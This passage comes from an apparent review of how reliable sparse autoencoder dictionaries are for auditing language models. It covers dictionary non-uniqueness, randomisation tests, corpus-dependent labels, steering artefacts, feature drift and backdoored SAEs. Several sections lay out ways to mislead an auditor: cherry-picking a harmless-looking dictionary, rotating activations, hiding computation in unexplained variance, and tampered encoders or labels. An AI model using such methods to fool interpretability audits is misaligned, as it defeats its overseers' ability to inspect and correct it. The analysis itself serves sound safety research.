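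More training data only partly helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a strict match in the large run at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. They also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the one trained on all of it, but only if, among other conditions, the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. The calendar example violates this condition, so no amount of data would decide between its two dictionaries.

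There is therefore direct evidence that dictionaries are not unique, but no one has tested whether this can be exploited. For example, a developer could train 20 dictionaries on one model and give an auditor the one whose labels look most harmless. The model would be unaltered and every dictionary would be honestly trained, so the auditor would find no sign of tampering.

### The randomisation test

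Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted Adebayo and colleagues' saliency-map test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, to dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. In one, they redrew every weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance as the original. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and redrew everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

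They then trained a new SAE on each version, had a language model label 100 latents per SAE, and scored the labels mostly by fuzzing, in which a second language model sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. The control scored near chance. In the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with another group's earlier work on one-layer transformers.

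With guided backpropagation, the saliency maps hardly changed when the weights did. Heap and colleagues instead trained a new dictionary for every network, and only the scores stayed similar. The labels for a random network may also be true, because a random transformer still turns each word into a recognisable pattern of activations. A latent that responds only to the word "lion" is therefore a correct finding about that network. The test discredits the score as evidence of learned computation, but it leaves open how much a particular dictionary reveals about a trained model.

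Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the networks, and tried the token entropy of a latent,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds to a single token has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract concepts. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone proves little, however, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer.

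Korznikov and colleagues' experiment amounts to the same test with the dictionary randomised instead of the model. Their partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so the usual scores do badly on both versions of the test. The scores may also depend on the subject matter. Heap and colleagues cite an experiment on transformers that play chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

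### Labels that depend on the corpus

Like concept vectors, the labels of latents usually rest on examples, in this case the passages from some corpus that activate the latent most.

Work on single neurons gave reason to distrust such labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked the sentences of four corpora by how strongly they activated a neuron in BERT's last layer, then read the top ten from each. For neuron 221, the top sentences suggested a different meaning in each of three corpora.

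| Corpus | Sentences that activate neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | Someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

A reader who saw only one of these lists would probably have found it convincing. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences. Across the four corpora, however, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Lists for random directions in the layer had a pattern about as often as lists for neurons (82%).

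Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT's activations are arranged. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster at the region's edge and to share a theme, even if the direction has no meaning.

Researchers developed SAEs partly to find directions with a single meaning, so latents might be expected to do better. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested about 250 latents at a time from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a larger model. They varied one step of the labelling process at a time, and asked how much of the variation in the scores came from lasting differences between latents:

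reliability = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within each latent).

A reliability of 1 means every latent keeps its score when the step changes. At 0, a latent's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The table gives the results for Pythia. In "simulation", a language model predicts the latent's activation on each token from the label, and in "detection" it picks out the passages that activate the latent.

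| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The language model that writes the labels | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Different passages from the same corpus were enough to change which latents scored highest. This did not show in the averages. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random networks also uses averages, so the unreliability of fuzzing for single latents does not refute it. But an auditor who used the scores to pick the ten best-understood latents would get a different ten with each sample of passages.

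A latent that responds only to program code should score differently on Wikipedia than on code, so part of the corpus effect is legitimate. But such differences in content don't explain why the ten highest-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten highest-scoring on C4, both collections of general text, overlapped less than expected by chance.

The latents' labels remained similar across conditions by two automatic measures of text similarity, whereas BERT's neuron 221 appeared to change its meaning completely. In this respect the results are less alarming than those for BERT, but such measures often rate loosely related descriptions as similar, so they could miss a real change. There is therefore direct evidence that the choice of corpus changes a label's score, but only indirect evidence that it can make the label false.

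The corpus used for labelling can also lack the concept altogether. *FADE* (2025) reports that this caused many of the poor descriptions in one public set for Gemma. For example, preprocessing had removed line breaks from the text, so a latent for line breaks could not get the right label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels based only on the strongest examples are more specific but miss more of the passages where the latent is weakly active.

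An attacker who supplies the corpus could use all of this. Altered images changed the automatic labels of units in image classifiers, but none of these language model studies tried the same attack on latents.

### The dictionary's own training distribution

An auditor interprets latents from their activations on real text. A fooling circuit works by telling artificial inputs from real ones, so it would not mislead the auditor here. This is a clear advantage over feature visualization, which uses artificial inputs.

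However, a dictionary also has a training distribution, and real text may fall outside it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studies refusal in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model in which a single known direction in the activations controls whether the model refuses a request. A dictionary trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few latents, and steering with its most relevant latent worked less well than steering with the direction itself. A dictionary trained on chat data did better at both. An auditor with only the web-text dictionary could have concluded that the model has no clear representation of refusal.

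A similar gap appears when an analyst picks latents with one dataset and uses them on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked in Gemma 2 for latents that indicate whether the model can answer a question. Some latents worked across datasets, but the standard search failed to find them.

One remedy is to match the dictionary's training text to the model. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) samples text from the model, prompted only with the marker that opens a text, and trains the dictionary on the result. Gerasimov and colleagues list this among the methods that improve agreement between training runs. However, this text may contain few examples of behaviour that the model shows only in response to unusual prompts, which may be the behaviour an auditor cares about most.

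Steering reintroduces artificial states. To check a label, researchers often add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations and see whether the output changes to match the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this at many strengths. In Qwen3-1.7B, one latent's top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", and without steering the model disclaimed being a person in 87.5% of answers to questions about itself. Adding the latent's direction at a strength of 500 replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative, philosophical voice, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar latent's direction made the model speak as a collective "we".

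Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes what the direction does in only one range of activation. The Qwen model's activations had an average length of about 1,577 on their prompts, so a steering push of 500 is large, and ordinary text may never produce a similar activation. The label could then be right for real text, while the steering result, like a feature visualization, describes how the model behaves on activations that real text doesn't produce. The result was cleaner in Gemma than in Qwen, where only a minority of the contemplative answers were fully coherent and a search through the 50 top-ranked latents found no other clean case.

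### Editing the model under a fixed dictionary

The most damaging attacks on saliency maps and feature visualizations retrained the network. The corresponding attack on a sparse dictionary would edit the language model so that the unchanged dictionary gave false readings while the model's answers stayed the same. A brief search found no such experiment. The attack on the CLIP rifle direction is similar, but it changed a visualization and involved no dictionary.

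Ordinary fine-tuning provides some indirect evidence. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the models' chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by only 7–8%, and about 5 points of that came from the switch to chat text. On identical text, the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For those tokens, only 10–50% of the latents active in at least one model were active in both.

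The difference matters for refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the base model and the 64 that responded most in the chat model. Only five were in both sets. They combined the latents in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's latents, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

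The chat model really does behave differently, so its latents should change, and this is not manipulation. But the result shows that a fixed dictionary can still reconstruct an edited model's activations well while quite different latents become active. An auditor who checked only reconstruction error would not notice the change, and labels written for the base model might no longer fit.

A crude version of the attack would be easier to catch. In a plain layered network, someone could rotate a layer's activations with a matrix R and undo the rotation in the next layer. The model's answers would stay the same, but the dictionary would receive Rh instead of h and activate the wrong latents. It would also reconstruct the rotated activations badly, because it wasn't trained on them, and a new dictionary trained on the edited model could learn the rotated directions. To avoid detection, an attacker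 would have to change the latents without raising the reconstruction error. There is probably some room for this, because even fully trained SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, about 15% of the variance in one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B. It is unknown whether a model could do much of its computation in that unexplained part.

### Dictionaries from someone else

An auditor who downloads a dictionary also has to trust its supplier. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a tampered SAE can make an unaltered language model behave as the attacker chooses when the model runs with the SAE inserted. An auditor avoids this risk by only reading the latents and leaving the model's own activations in place. The reading could still be false if the supplier had altered the encoder or the labels, but the effect of that separate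 attack on auditors has not yet been tested.

Training a second dictionary and comparing it with the supplied one is a weak check for tampering, because separate training runs can learn different latents. Two untampered runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, so a latent missing from the second dictionary is no sign of tampering. The auditor can instead test a supplied latent directly by collecting new passages that fit its label and others that do not, then measuring how often the latent is active on each set.
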